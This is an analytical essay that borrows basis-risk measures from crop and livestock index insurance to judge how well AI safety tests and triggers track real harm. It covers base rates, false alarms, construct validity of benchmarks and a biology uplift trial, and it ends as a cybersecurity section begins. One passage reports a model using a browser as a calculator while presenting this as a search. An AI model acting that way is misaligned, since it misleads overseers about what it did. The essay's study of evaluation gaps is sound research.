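Average wealth is $105 either way, but the worst outcome has fallen from $45 to $15 because the farmer has lost both the crop and the premium. Ordinary indemnity insurance at the same price would raise the worst outcome to $105. An extremely cautious person, who judges a choice only by its worst possible result, would therefore buy full indemnity cover and no index cover. This person would refuse index cover at any price above zero, because paying the premium makes the worst outcome worse.

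Morsink and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary Ghanaian farmer, Angela, who pays 100 cedis to insure her maize against too little rain. Locusts damage the crop, and then a flood destroys it. The policy pays nothing because it covers only low rainfall. Angela has also borrowed money for better seed and fertiliser, which she might not have done without the insurance.

Less extreme buyers weigh all four rows. When a policy costs more than its expected claims, people who don't mind risk refuse it because it loses money on average, and extremely cautious people refuse it because of the first row. Only those in between buy, so demand first rises with caution and then falls. Clarke shows that the most cautious farmers can buy the least without being confused. The economists who found this pattern had taken it as a sign of confusion.

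He also shows that the most cautious buyers would go from no cover to full cover if somebody refunded the premium whenever a loss went unpaid, because their worst case would then be no worse than having no insurance. He doubts that an insurer could offer this refund cheaply, since it would have to verify losses again. Local groups who already know whose crop failed might manage it.

### The price at which nobody should buy

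A high enough price puts off every risk-averse buyer, whatever the degree of caution. Let m be the price as a multiple of expected claims, so that each dollar of cover costs qm. After a loss, the chance that the policy pays is (p − r)/p, or 1 − r/p. Cover is worth having only if it leaves people better off, on average, in the years when they have suffered a loss, which requires

1 − r/p > qm

For the farmer with $135, doubling the price raises the premium to $60. After a loss, the policy pays $90 two times in three, which also averages $60. In bad years the farmer therefore gets back, on average, only the premium, and in most good years the policy costs $60. Clarke proves that no risk-averse person who maximises expected utility should buy any cover at that price or above. The break-even multiple here is 2, the same as the trigger's lift. The two are always equal when all payouts are the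 same size, so the lift is then the upper limit on the markup.

He applied the calculation to 261 matched records of harvests and payouts for maize growers in a developing country that he had to leave unnamed. The average payout was 29.7% of the maximum, and in the worst harvests it was 52.0%. Dividing the second by the first gives a break-even multiple of 1.75. He then looked at prices in India, where one team of economists had calculated multiples between 1.75 and 5.26 for seven unsubsidised rainfall policies. At those prices, a good financial adviser would have recommended not buying.

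The argument is sound, but the 52.0% is an average over only 13 observations, the bottom twentieth of harvests. Five of those 13 received nothing, so a couple more payouts would have moved the threshold noticeably. Applying the result to India also assumes that payouts tracked harvests there about as well as in the unnamed country, as Clarke acknowledges. The later Indian data offer a rough check. If every significant payment were the same size, the lift in those data would put the break-even multiple even lower, at about 1.4. Using the actual sizes, Morsink and colleagues found that a farmer in a catastrophic year got back an average of $1.01 for each dollar of commercial premium.

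### Is the problem the mismatch or the price?

Lichtenberg and Iglesias (2022), in *Index insurance and basis risk*, replied that economists had been blaming the wrong thing. They kept Clarke's table but changed one assumption. Clarke's farmers can choose how much cover to buy, but not how bad the weather must be before the policy pays. If they can choose both, they may prefer a policy that misses more losses, because it is cheaper.

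This is worthwhile when the premium falls by a larger proportion than the chance of a payout after a loss. Suppose the farmer with $135 can switch to a stricter trigger that pays half as often because it drops all the false alarms and a quarter of the hits. The chance of going unpaid after a loss rises from a third to a half. But the fair premium falls from $30 to $15, so the worst outcome improves from $15 to $30, and the break-even multiple rises from 2 to 3. The farmer is better off with the stricter trigger, even though it does worse on the usual measure of missed harm.

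Lichtenberg and Iglesias then simulated 540 combinations of price, caution, variability and index quality. When insurance was priced at 1.8 times expected claims, farmers who could choose the trigger were about 30 percentage points more likely to buy. These farmers picked policies that paid a sixth to a quarter as often as the standard policy. At fair or subsidised prices, being able to choose the trigger made no difference because everyone bought anyway. Lichtenberg and Iglesias concluded that cost is a bigger obstacle than basis risk, and that existing policies may contain less basis risk than buyers would prefer.

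Their evidence comes from a model, as they say, and they call for field trials. The comparison also somewhat favors the alternative, because the standard policy in the simulations pays whenever the index is below average, which is half the time, so there was a lot of expensive cover to remove. The disagreement with Clarke is also smaller than it looks, because price and mismatch are in the same inequality, 1 − r/p > qm. At a fair price, any index that does better than chance will attract some demand, so Clarke's result for ordinary buyers already needs a markup. Only his extremely cautious buyer refuses because of mismatch alone.

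There is some direct evidence that gaps in cover themselves put people off insurance. In an experiment with Ethiopian farmers, Kramer, Porter and Wassie (2026, *Basis risk, social comparison, perceptions of fairness, and demand for insurance*) found that complete cover raised both what farmers would pay and how fair they thought the outcome was. The effect was concentrated among men and people who knew little about insurance.

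*When Indemnity Insurance Fails* (Avanzi, Falden and Steffensen, 2025) supports the point about cost. A household on a tight budget can often afford indemnity cover only with a deductible so large that the policy is nearly useless. In the paper's model, such a household benefits more from a modest fixed payment after each disaster, but this advantage disappears once it can afford proper indemnity cover. The model also assumes that the trigger fires for every loss, so the missed-harm cell, which causes the problem in Clarke's model, is empty.

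### Rare harms and mostly wrong flags

Serious AI harms should be much rarer than failed harvests, and the rarer a harm is, the larger the share of flags that are false, even if the test's error rates stay the same. Suppose developers make 1,000 releases, of which 10 would cause serious harm if nobody intervened. A test that flags 80% of the harmful releases and 10% of the rest would produce 8 correct flags and 99 false ones, so about 7% of its flags would be correct.

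| | Indian rainfall policies | Invented AI test |
|---|---|---|
| How common harm is | 6.1% | 1% |
| Hit rate | 49% | 80% |
| False-alarm rate | 35% | 10% |
| Share of flags or payments that are right | 8% | 7% |
| Lift | 1.4 | 7.5 |
| Chance of harm when the trigger is silent | 4.8% | 0.2% |

The AI test is far better than the rainfall index, but its flags are right slightly less often because harmful releases are rare. Before the test, the odds that a release is harmful are 1 to 99. A flag is eight times as likely for a harmful release as for a harmless one, so it raises those odds to 8 to 99. For half the flags to be right, the test would have to flag fewer than 1% of harmless releases.

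Doctors have long known that when a disease is rare, most positive screening results can be false alarms. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026) applies the same reasoning to the flags that courts use to mark defendants as likely to be violent. It finds that the major validation studies usually report how well a tool ranks people overall, but rarely how many of those flagged as high-risk go on to commit violence. Developers who publish a model's score on a dangerous-capability test omit the equivalent figure, but with more reason, because nobody knows how common the harm is.

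Accuracy, the share of all cases a test gets right, is misleading here. The invented test is right about 899 releases out of 1,000, but a test that never flagged anything would be right about 990. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) warns of the same problem with tools that try to predict risky behaviour by AI agents, because a predictor can miss a lot of risk and still look accurate when most records are harmless.

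*SITO* (2026) tested a commercial service that screens text for harmful content. On messages about gambling harm, the service caught 85.6% of the harmful ones and flagged none of the harmless ones. But the test had only 236 cases, so the true false-alarm rate could plausibly be as high as 3.2%, and the true hit rate as low as 78.1%. At those rates, if 1% of real messages were harmful, only about one flag in five would be right. If 10% were harmful, nearly three in four would be. A buyer therefore can't tell how useful the service would be from the test result without knowing what share of their messages are harmful.

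The frequency of a harm also affects what a failure rate means. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* multiplies the share of harmful requests that a model fails to refuse by how common such requests are in a large collection of real chatbot conversations. Google's older Gemini 1.5 Pro failed to refuse 30% of test requests for sexual content and 23% of those involving violence or extremism. After the adjustment, failures on sexual content were almost ten times as frequent as failures on violence or extremism. The adjustment is useful for everyday harms, but it gives little information about severity and can't be applied to a catastrophe that appears in no conversation log.

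A trigger can be useful even if most of its flags are wrong. If developers respond to each flag with another week of testing, finding 8 dangerous releases may be worth the 107 extra weeks. If they respond by canceling the release, they will cancel 99 harmless products and press for a higher threshold. The trigger is also informative when it doesn't fire, because the chance that the release is harmful falls from 1% to 0.2%. But two of the ten harmful releases are among the 893 that passed, and their results don't distinguish them from the other 891.

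### When a trigger is worse than none

Clarke's farmer pays a premium for the trigger. When a developer or government adopts a trigger, it may give up precautions that it used to apply to every model, such as vetting users, monitoring traffic or releasing in stages. Clarke did not write about AI, and the condition below extends his reasoning, with harm in place of lost wealth.

Suppose that standing precautions cut harm by a share b, whichever model it comes from. Expected harm with them is

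p(1 − b)

Now the developer drops them and relies on a trigger, whose safeguards cut harm by a share s when it fires. Missed harms arrive in full, and the rest arrive reduced:

r + (p − r)(1 − s) = p − s(p − r)

The trigger does better only if the second quantity is smaller than the first, which means s(p − r) > pb. Dividing by p gives

s(1 − r/p) > b

The inequality requires the hit rate times the strength of the safeguards to exceed the strength of what they replaced. It has the same form as Clarke's rule for the price at which nobody should buy, with b replacing the premium. It leaves out the harm from false alarms, and counting that would make the trigger look worse.

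Suppose the invented test, with its hit rate of 80%, turns on safeguards that prevent 60% of the harm in the cases it catches. Overall, that prevents 48% of the harm. If the old precautions prevented half, replacing them with the trigger has made things slightly worse, even though the test and the safeguards are both fairly good. With the Indian index's hit rate of 49%, even perfect safeguards would prevent less harm than precautions that halved it. Lichtenberg and Iglesias cite studies from several countries in which 16% to 36% of significant losses went unpaid. An AI trigger that missed as much could not match precautions that prevented more than 84% of the harm, or more than 64% at the worse end of that range.

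These figures treat all harms as equal in size. The missed harms may tend to be the largest, for example when a model is dangerous in a way nobody thought to test for. In that case, r/p should be the missed share of total damage instead of the missed share of cases, which makes the condition harder to meet.

Developers rarely drop every precaution at once. They might more often relax the precautions for models that pass, but keep them for flagged models and add the new safeguards. The table compares the arrangements for the ten harmful releases, with b at 50% and s at 60%. The last two rows assume that the safeguards remove 60% of the harm that remains after the precautions.

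| Arrangement | Harm remaining, out of 10 |
|---|---|
| Standing precautions, no trigger | 5.0 |
| Trigger replaces the precautions | 5.2 |
| Precautions dropped only for models that pass | 3.6 |
| Precautions kept for all, trigger added | 2.6 |

Relaxing precautions for models that pass the test works well in this example because the precautions were mediocre. If they had prevented 90% of harm, dropping them for models that pass would raise the remaining harm from 1.0 to about 2.3, and nearly all of that would come from the two releases the test missed. A compute threshold used as a first filter can work this way.

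The result does not apply to a trigger that displaces nothing. Such a trigger can only reduce harm or leave it unchanged, and the only argument against it is the burden of its false alarms. But displacement can be informal. Malawi's government had counted on its drought payout, and that kind of reliance is not written into any contract. Angela's loan is another example.

An insurer can refund a farmer's premium after a missed loss, but AI has no equivalent remedy, because restoring a precaution after a harmful release comes too late for that release. Someone who cared only about the worst case would therefore refuse any trigger that required giving up even a small precaution, just as Clarke's most cautious farmer refuses insurance at any price. They would accept a trigger added to existing precautions.

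Experiments can test whether people drop other protection when they get a trigger. In *Insurance and the demand for adaptation*, Burlig, Dar and colleagues (2026) gave farmers in flood-prone West Bengal free flood insurance, in a randomised trial across 300 villages, and then measured demand for flood-tolerant seed. Insured farmers wanted slightly more of the seed. The researchers' model allows demand to rise or fall, depending on how far the insurance and the seed protect against the same shocks. The result is encouraging for triggers in general, but it is weak evidence about AI developers. The farmers got their insurance free, while a developer's tests and precautions share one budget and one release schedule. A biology test and a filter on biology questions also address the same danger, so a good test result is an obvious argument for loosening the filter.

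## Measuring how large the mismatch is

A table of hits and misses doesn't record amounts. It would count Malawi's corrected policy as a hit, even though the policy covered only about 2% of the estimated response cost. Insurers therefore subtract the index's predicted loss or payout, I, from the actual loss, L, for each season. The gap, L − I, is positive when the index falls short.

### Ways of averaging the gap

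The average gap shows whether an index runs high or low overall, but a policy that pays far too little one year and far too much the next can have an average gap of zero. Squaring each gap before averaging prevents this cancellation. It also gives large gaps more weight, so one gap of 10 counts as much as a hundred gaps of 1. Squaring still treats an underpayment and an overpayment of the same size as equally bad, although most policyholders would consider the underpayment worse.

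Maier and Scherer (2025), in *Expectiles as basis risk-optimal payment schemes in parametric insurance*, weight the two errors differently. They multiply each shortfall by α and each overpayment by 1 − α, and then square the results. If α is 0.75, a shortfall counts three times as much as an equal overpayment before squaring and nine times as much afterwards. For a given reading of the index, the payout with the smallest average penalty is the one at which

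9 × average shortfall = average overpayment

With equal weights the 9 becomes a 1, and the best payout is the mean of the losses that follow that reading. Statisticians call the best payout under unequal weights an expectile, or a conditional expectile when they calculate it separately for each reading of the index. Its level is α²/(α² + (1 − α)²), which is 0.9 here and 0.5 for the mean.

Suppose that after a certain reading, farmers lose nothing half the time and $100 the other half. If underpayment and overpayment are weighted equally, the best payout is $50. If underpayment is weighted nine times as heavily, the best payout y solves 9 × (100 − y) = y, so it rises to $90. A developer could choose the strength of its safeguards in the same way. If it considers a missed harm much worse than an unnecessary restriction, its safeguards at a given test score should be strong enough for a model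 much more dangerous than the average model with that score.

Changing the payout doesn't reduce the mismatch from losses that occur when the trigger doesn't fire. In Maier and Scherer's formula, the square of each such loss stays in the penalty whatever the policy pays at other times. They also advise against relying on index cover alone when losses are heavy-tailed, meaning a few extreme losses can dominate the total. AI catastrophes may well be heavy-tailed, in which case the mismatch from a single event could outweigh every other mismatch in the record.

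All these measures need the index and the harm to be in the same units. An AI test score is usually a percentage of answers, and there is no agreed way to convert it into injuries or dollars. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* warns that halving a toxicity score does not necessarily halve the harm. Only 36 of the 210 safety benchmarks it reviews distinguish between levels of severity. Correlation is a tempting measure for AI because it needs no conversion.

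### How a high correlation can hide the worst cases

Correlation runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line, but not how close their values are. An index that always paid a tenth of the loss would therefore have a correlation of 1. Morsink and colleagues also object that correlation gives missed harms and false alarms equal weight.

An invented dataset illustrates a further problem. In it, ten AI deployments cause harms from 0 to 90, and two tests predict those harms on the same scale.

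| Actual harm | 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 70 | 80 | 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test A | 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 60 | 50 | 40 |
| Test B | 40 | 50 | 10 | 60 | 0 | 30 | 20 | 70 | 80 | 90 |

Test A is exactly right for harms up to 60, but above that its scores fall as the harm gets worse. This could happen if the worst harms happen in a way the test does not cover. Test B is mostly noise for small harms but exactly right for the three largest. Suppose a score above 65 triggers extra safeguards.

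| Measure | Test A | Test B |
|---|---|---|
| Average gap | 9 | 0 |
| Average squared gap | 350 | 780 |
| Squared gap, weights of 0.9 for shortfalls and 0.1 for overestimates | 315 | 374 |
| Correlation with harm | 0.84 | 0.53 |
| Three worst harms that set off the trigger | 0 | 3 |
| False alarms | 0 | 0 |

Test A has the higher correlation and the smaller squared gap, even with shortfalls weighted nine to one. Test B looks better on the average gap only because its errors cancel out. But Test A is useless for safeguards that start at a threshold, because its trigger never fires, while Test B's catches all three of the worst cases. Test A might still be the better choice if safeguards increased smoothly with the score.

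Tail dependence measures how often an index and a loss are extreme together. To estimate it, an analyst takes the worst 10% of losses and finds the share in which the index was also in its worst 10%, then repeats this for the worst 5%, the worst 1% and so on. If this share settles above zero as the cutoff tightens, the index and the loss are tail-dependent. Two quantities that jointly follow the normal distribution, or bell curve, have no tail dependence at any correlation below 1, so a correlation of 0.9 doesn't show that an index will register a disaster.

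Some indices track losses more closely in a disaster than in an ordinary year. Negi and Ramaswami (2018), in *Basis Risk in Index Insurance*, compared rainfall with the yields of nine crops across 311 Indian districts from 1966 to 2011, and found the link strongest for large deviations. In their simulations, insurance gave farmers the most value for its cost when it covered only extreme losses. This supports the stricter triggers that Lichtenberg and Iglesias favour. But the Indian policies that Morsink and colleagues studied paid almost the same on average however bad the harvest was. Rainfall may therefore track disastrous harvests more closely than those policies' payouts did.

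Nobody has comparable data for AI. A test that nearly every strong model passes would probably behave like Test A, because its scores stop rising even though the danger may still be growing.

### Design error and local variation

A household's loss can differ from the index because the index is wrong about the whole district, or because the household fared differently from its neighbours. If A is the average loss in the district, the mismatch splits as follows:

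Var(L − I) = Var(A − I) + Var(L − A) + 2 Cov(A − I, L − A)

Var is variance, the average squared distance from the mean. Cov is covariance, which is positive when two quantities tend to be high together. Var(A − I) is the design error, and Var(L − A) is the local variation. A better index can reduce design error, but the insurer can reduce local variation only by redrawing the district. If local variation is four times as large as design error and the two are unrelated, a perfect index removes only a fifth of the mismatch.

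The same algebra shows when insurance adds to a household's risk. Leaving the premium aside, full cover reduces the variance of what the household loses only if

Var(I) < 2 Cov(L, I)

A household whose losses seldom follow the index fails this condition and would have steadier finances without the policy.

*Index insurance quality and basis risk* (Jensen, Barrett and Mude, 2016) measured both parts for livestock insurance in northern Kenya. A formula used satellite readings of how green the vegetation was to predict the death rate of animals in each district, and the policy paid when the prediction exceeded 15%. The designers had fitted the formula to past herd losses to minimise basis risk, so this should have been close to a best case. Because the index and the loss were both shares of a herd, the researchers could subtract one from the other.

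The data came from a survey of households over eight half-year seasons. The policy cut households' exposure to large shared losses by about 63%, but left them with about 69% of their original risk from severe losses. The working paper, *Basis Risk and the Welfare Gains from Index Insurance* (2014), explains that so much risk remained because large shared losses made up only about a fifth of the risk from severe losses, even though drought was the largest single cause of death among the animals. The rest came mostly from herds that died while the neighbours' herds survived. Location and household characteristics together explained less than a quarter of the differences in households' exposure to these local losses.

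Design error was smaller but easy to find. The index produced 32 readings across four districts and eight seasons, including 8 false alarms and 4 missed harms. Some of the false alarms were useful, because in several seasons a minority of households lost many animals and received a payment even though the district's average loss stayed below 15%. The sample of 736 households leaves out any that had no animals left at one of the surveys, so Jensen and colleagues think it probably understates the worst losses.

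Drawing smaller districts would have helped, but more in some places than others. The share of risk that households had in common more than doubled when the researchers compared households within small localities instead of across the whole region. But in 5 of the 16 localities, that share was still below 15%, so even a perfectly accurate index could not cover much of the risk there.

For AI, the group might be all the deployments of one model. Design error is then the gap between the model's score and the average harm across those deployments, and local variation is how far one deployment departs from that average. In *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026) give an idea of how large local variation could be by simulating 25,000 tasks that AI agents carried out for different kinds of customer. An insurer that knew only which product the customer used mispriced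 the expected loss by an average of $17,700 per task. The average error fell to $569 for an insurer that also knew the customer, the task and the agent's recorded actions. The researchers set the rules that generated the losses, so these figures only illustrate the problem. Still, a better test of the underlying model would not have closed the gap between the two insurers, because the differences lay in the customers and the tasks.

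### The named peril and every other peril

Whether an index has failed also depends on which losses it was supposed to track. Morsink and colleagues call the mismatch between payouts and losses from the peril named in the contract "insured peril basis risk". They call the mismatch between payouts and all production losses, whatever the cause, "production smoothing basis risk". Angela, their imaginary farmer, had a low-rainfall policy that paid nothing after a flood. Her loss counts as a missed harm only in the second sense, because the insurer had kept to a contract that didn't cover floods.

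They consider the broader measure especially important when the aim is to reduce poverty. If floods cause most of the losses in a region, they write, it would be irresponsible to sell drought cover just because it is cheaper and easier to design. They propose two indicators, and an insurer can calculate each for the named peril or for all losses:

- The *probability of catastrophic basis risk* is the chance that a farmer receives no payment after a catastrophic loss, which they set at more than 70% of average production.
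- The *catastrophic performance ratio* is the average payment after a catastrophic loss, divided by the commercial premium.

In their view, a ratio of 6 means reliable cover, while 1.1 is poor value for someone who cares most about the worst case. The Indian policies scored about 1. Neither indicator measures false alarms directly, though false alarms raise the premium and so lower the ratio.

Researchers can collect fairly simple data by asking farmers which of the past ten years were good or bad, and which of the bad years the named peril caused. Farmers can usually remember this even when they have forgotten the size of each harvest. Morsink and colleagues prefer production records where they exist.

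An AI test can have the same gap between the two kinds of mismatch. Suppose a developer tests its models for help with biological weapons, and its models later contribute to 20 serious incidents, 8 biological and 12 involving cyberattacks. The test had flagged the model in 6 of the biological cases and none of the others. It therefore missed 25% of the incidents involving the named hazard (2 of 8) and 70% of all serious incidents (14 of 20). Both figures are right, but a reader who sees only the 25% will greatly overestimate how much serious harm the trigger catches.

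Most safety tests cover only risks that their designers defined in advance. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* finds that this is true of 170 of its 210 benchmarks, or 81%, and that only 72 specify which risks they leave out. Developers can add tests for more hazards, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that testing before release cannot anticipate every way a model may fail.

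### Whether a test measures what it names

A test may also fail to measure the hazard it is named after. Psychologists use the term construct validity for the degree to which a score is evidence about what the test is meant to measure. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences.

| What the reviewers found | Share |
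|---|---|
| The benchmark's authors defined what it measures | 78.2% |
| The definition was contested (among those that gave one) | 47.8% |
| The benchmark used complete real-world tasks | Under 10% |
| The authors compared it with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |
| The authors offered evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
| The authors used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results | 16.0% |

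The 53.4% is generous, since it includes authors who only suggested that their design captured users' intentions better. When two reviewers coded the same paper, their agreement was moderate, averaging 0.524 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Only 8.1% of the benchmarks reviewed concerned alignment, so the shares may differ for safety tests.

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of them about safety. Benchmarks for the same safety concept often ranked the models quite differently. One widely used measure of bias correlated more closely with reasoning benchmarks than with other measures of bias, so a model's bias score may improve because the model reasons better. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) finds that even a single refusal benchmark reflects several separate traits.

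Part of the disagreement comes from how answers are scored. In *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026) took five safety benchmarks that draw on AI companies' usage policies and scored 13 models' answers to each benchmark's questions with all five scoring methods. Changing the scoring method moved the results more than changing the questions did, though they call this suggestive because the sample is small. On one set of questions, the original method classified 97% of answers as unsafe, while the other four classified roughly 45%, 35%, 29% and 12% of the same answers as unsafe. A rule with a 50% threshold would be triggered only under the original method.

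They also checked whether different benchmarks' results for the same type of harm agreed more than a single benchmark's results for different types of harm. This was true for 4 of 10 types. Benchmarks agreed more on concrete harms such as fraud than on privacy or hate, where more depends on context. Such checks can expose a bad test but can't prove that a test measures the harm, because several tests may agree with each other and all miss it.

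### Records that pair scores with harms

Measuring basis risk as the Kenyan researchers did would require a record for each AI deployment that pairs its score before release with any harm that followed. Each record would also need the cause of the harm, the amount of use and the safeguards in place. The dataset would have to include deployments that caused no harm, because the false-alarm rate can't be calculated without them. Xu and colleagues note that no histories of settled claims yet exist for AI agents.

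The nearest thing to a measurement of this mismatch is a set of forecasts from OpenAI, which concern misbehaviour rather than harm. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real conversations with an older model and had the new model write the next reply. An AI grader counted how often each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour appeared in these replies. After release, the same grader counted misbehaviour in the new model's real conversations. Three releases gave 60 pairs of predicted and observed rates.

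OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.91 between forecast and observed rates on a logarithmic scale, with a typical error of a factor of 1.5. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was a factor of 21, for cases where the model used a web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000, and the observed rate was 35.2. Overall, the forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no more accurate than assuming that rates would stay the same as for the previous model, although they were more accurate for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of 1.5 or more.

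A correlation of 0.91 is therefore less impressive than it sounds, because some kinds of misbehaviour are far more common than others, and a forecast can get most of that ordering right without predicting what will change. The shared grader is another weakness, because if it misses a type of misbehaviour both before and after release, the two rates will still match. Even so, few developers have published forecasts that could be proved wrong in this way, and the large error is known only because Williams and colleagues checked.

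### What a short record can show

A clean record is weak evidence when it is short. Suppose each deployment independently causes harm with probability p. The chance that n deployments all pass without harm is (1 − p)^n. The highest p that would still produce such a record 5% of the time solves

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

which gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. This is the 95% upper bound. A hundred harmless deployments are compatible with a harm rate of up to about 3%, and it takes about 30,000 to bring the bound down to 1 in 10,000.

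The rule assumes that somebody would have noticed any harm and that the deployments are independent. A thousand companies using one model are exposed to the same flaws, so they provide much less evidence than a thousand unrelated cases. Estimating the chance that the next model will cause a catastrophe may require counting earlier models rather than deployments. Fifty harmless releases would put the upper bound on that chance at about 6%, and even that assumes the next model is no more dangerous than the last fifty.

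Even very large samples can miss rare failures. OpenAI does not expect its simulations to measure behaviour rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. If a failure occurs once in ten million conversations, a sample of one million has about a 10% chance of containing at least one example.

Hit rates are hard to estimate precisely because harms are few. If a trigger has caught 8 of 10 harms, the 95% confidence interval for its true hit rate runs from 44% to 97%. With a true rate of 44%, it would catch 8 or more of 10 only about 2.5% of the time, and with a true rate of 97%, it would catch 8 or fewer about as rarely. With 80 catches out of 100, the interval narrows to 71% to 87%.

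If the safeguards prevent 60% of the harm in the cases that the trigger catches, that interval implies that the trigger as a whole prevents between 27% and 58% of the harm. A developer could not tell from those ten cases whether the trigger could replace precautions that prevent half the harm.

Morsink and colleagues pooled data from 270 similar policies, because a policy that pays once in ten years would need decades of data on its own, and by then farming would have changed. AI developers could pool their records too, but models change faster than farming does, and several developers' models may fail in the same way at the same time.

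### Substitutes for a record of harm

Incident databases are the most obvious substitute. They show how harm can happen, and Xu and colleagues used 10,037 records from a public database of security incidents to check that their method covered the main ways a loss can happen. But these databases leave out deployments that caused no harm, so they can't be used to calculate how often harm occurs. They also include only incidents that someone noticed and chose to report.

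Uneven reporting can distort even the hit rate, which is calculated from harmful cases alone. Suppose a trigger catches half of all harms. Developers watch flagged models closely, so 80% of the harms from those models reach the database, compared with 20% of the harms from unflagged models. For every 100 harms, the database then holds 40 that the trigger caught and 10 that it missed, which makes the hit rate look like 80% instead of 50%. The hit rate could also look too low, if journalists take more interest in failures of models that their developers had called safe.

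Near misses, in which a dangerous failure happened to do no harm, are more common than disasters and give earlier warning. OpenAI paused internal use of a long-running model after a series of incidents and built new tests from the failures it had observed. Improving the model's results on those tests also made its behaviour safer in use. This is good evidence that near misses help developers fix the same kind of failure, but little evidence of how many near misses occur for each disaster, a ratio that probably varies by hazard. Outsiders will also see few near misses under the Californian and New York reporting rules.

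Experts can estimate what no record contains, including hazards that have never caused harm, but they can agree and still be wrong. Xu and colleagues had experts audit 300 of the loss estimates that their rules produced, and the experts accepted 295 unchanged. The rules therefore look sensible to people in the field, but no real losses were available to check the estimates against. Expert forecasts are more informative when they include some questions whose answers will soon be known, because others can then check how accurate each expert is.

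Trials of intermediate steps provide the firmest evidence, because researchers can choose the sample size and include a comparison group. An uplift trial, for example, compares how well people do a task with and without AI help. It measures only one step, so the estimate of harm still depends on the others. Suppose a trial shows that a model doubles the chance of completing a dangerous project, from 5% to 10%. If estimates of how many people would try range from 1 to 100 a year, the expected number of successes with the model's help ranges from 0.1 to 10 a year. A larger trial would make the 10% more precise but leave that hundredfold range almost unchanged.

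## Dangerous-capability scores compared with real-world outcomes

Researchers have now studied steps between a test score and a catastrophe for several abilities that developers test, including helping with biological weapons, breaking into computer systems and doing AI research. One such step is whether a novice can finish a laboratory task with a model's help. The results can be compared with the test scores of models of about the same age. A high score without success at the step studied looks like a false alarm, and success that no score predicted looks like a missed harm. Because none of these studies observed a catastrophe, later steps could still change either conclusion.

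### Biology

The Virology Capabilities Test covers how to carry out laboratory methods and troubleshoot experiments. It excludes openly hazardous material but includes topics relevant to both medicine and weapons. In results published by Götting and colleagues in 2025, expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions matched to their own specialities, while OpenAI's o3 model scored 43.8%.

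Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether novices could turn such knowledge into laboratory results. They gave 153 people from the Boston area, mostly undergraduates, access to an equipped laboratory for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They randomly assigned 76 participants to use only the internet. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including o3, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

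Participants worked alone on five tasks that together model how a laboratory makes a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who judged the results did not know which participants had used AI. The main measure, which the researchers had registered in advance, was the share of participants who completed all three core tasks.

| Outcome | With AI | Internet only | Ratio | P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
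| All three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 0.79 | 0.759 |
| Cell culture, all participants | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 | 0.059 |
| Cell culture, regular attenders only | 79.7% | 62.5% | 1.28 | 0.025 |

P is the chance of a result at least this favourable to AI if AI made no difference. Only the last row is significant at the usual 0.05 threshold, and it leaves out people who dropped out or missed too many sessions.

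The secondary results mostly favour AI by a small margin. The AI group had higher success rates on four of the five tasks and finished cell culture about six days sooner. When the researchers divided the work into 22 steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. After seeing how few people had finished, the researchers pooled the data from all the tasks and estimated that AI raises the chance of success on a typical task by a factor of 1.42. The 95% interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI modestly lowering the chance of success or greatly raising it.

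The main result is just as uncertain. The estimated ratio of the AI group's completion rate to the internet group's is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. If the internet group's true rate were 6.6%, the AI group's could be from about 1.6% to 17%. Hong and colleagues had planned for much higher rates, 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the rates they found, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completion. The trial is good evidence against a dramatic effect on novices, but it could easily have missed a moderate effect.

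Hong and colleagues suggest two reasons why the models' exam results did not carry over to laboratory work. First, experts write the benchmark questions in technical language, while a novice may not know what to ask or may not recognise a wrong answer. Second, laboratory work depends on manual skill, which is hard to learn from text. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Between the second and eighth weeks, the AI users became less convinced that the models helped them, while the other group became more convinced that AI would have helped. Participants who used the models more heavily did no better at cell culture.

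The trial was easier than a real attempt in some ways and harder in others. The researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some tasks and did not ask anyone to join the steps into one project. But participants had only four hours of training in using AI and could not study outside the sessions. A determined attacker would face neither limit and might recruit someone with experience, whereas the trial excluded anyone with more than two weeks of relevant laboratory practice. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

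For novices using mid-2025 models, the virology score resembles a false alarm. A score twice that of experts did not mean that beginners could now do the work. The trial doesn't settle the question for later models or trained biologists. Anthropic's judgement on Mythos 5.1 drew on exercises with human participants, which are closer than a written exam to what Anthropic's thresholds describe, although good advice in an exercise still falls short of a finished experiment.

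### Cybersecurity

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and limited it to selected organisations, which used it to secure their own software under Project Glasswing. The company described a leap in two skills, both of which an attacker needs: finding flaws in software and writing exploits, the code that takes advantage of those flaws. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviews the public evidence on each.

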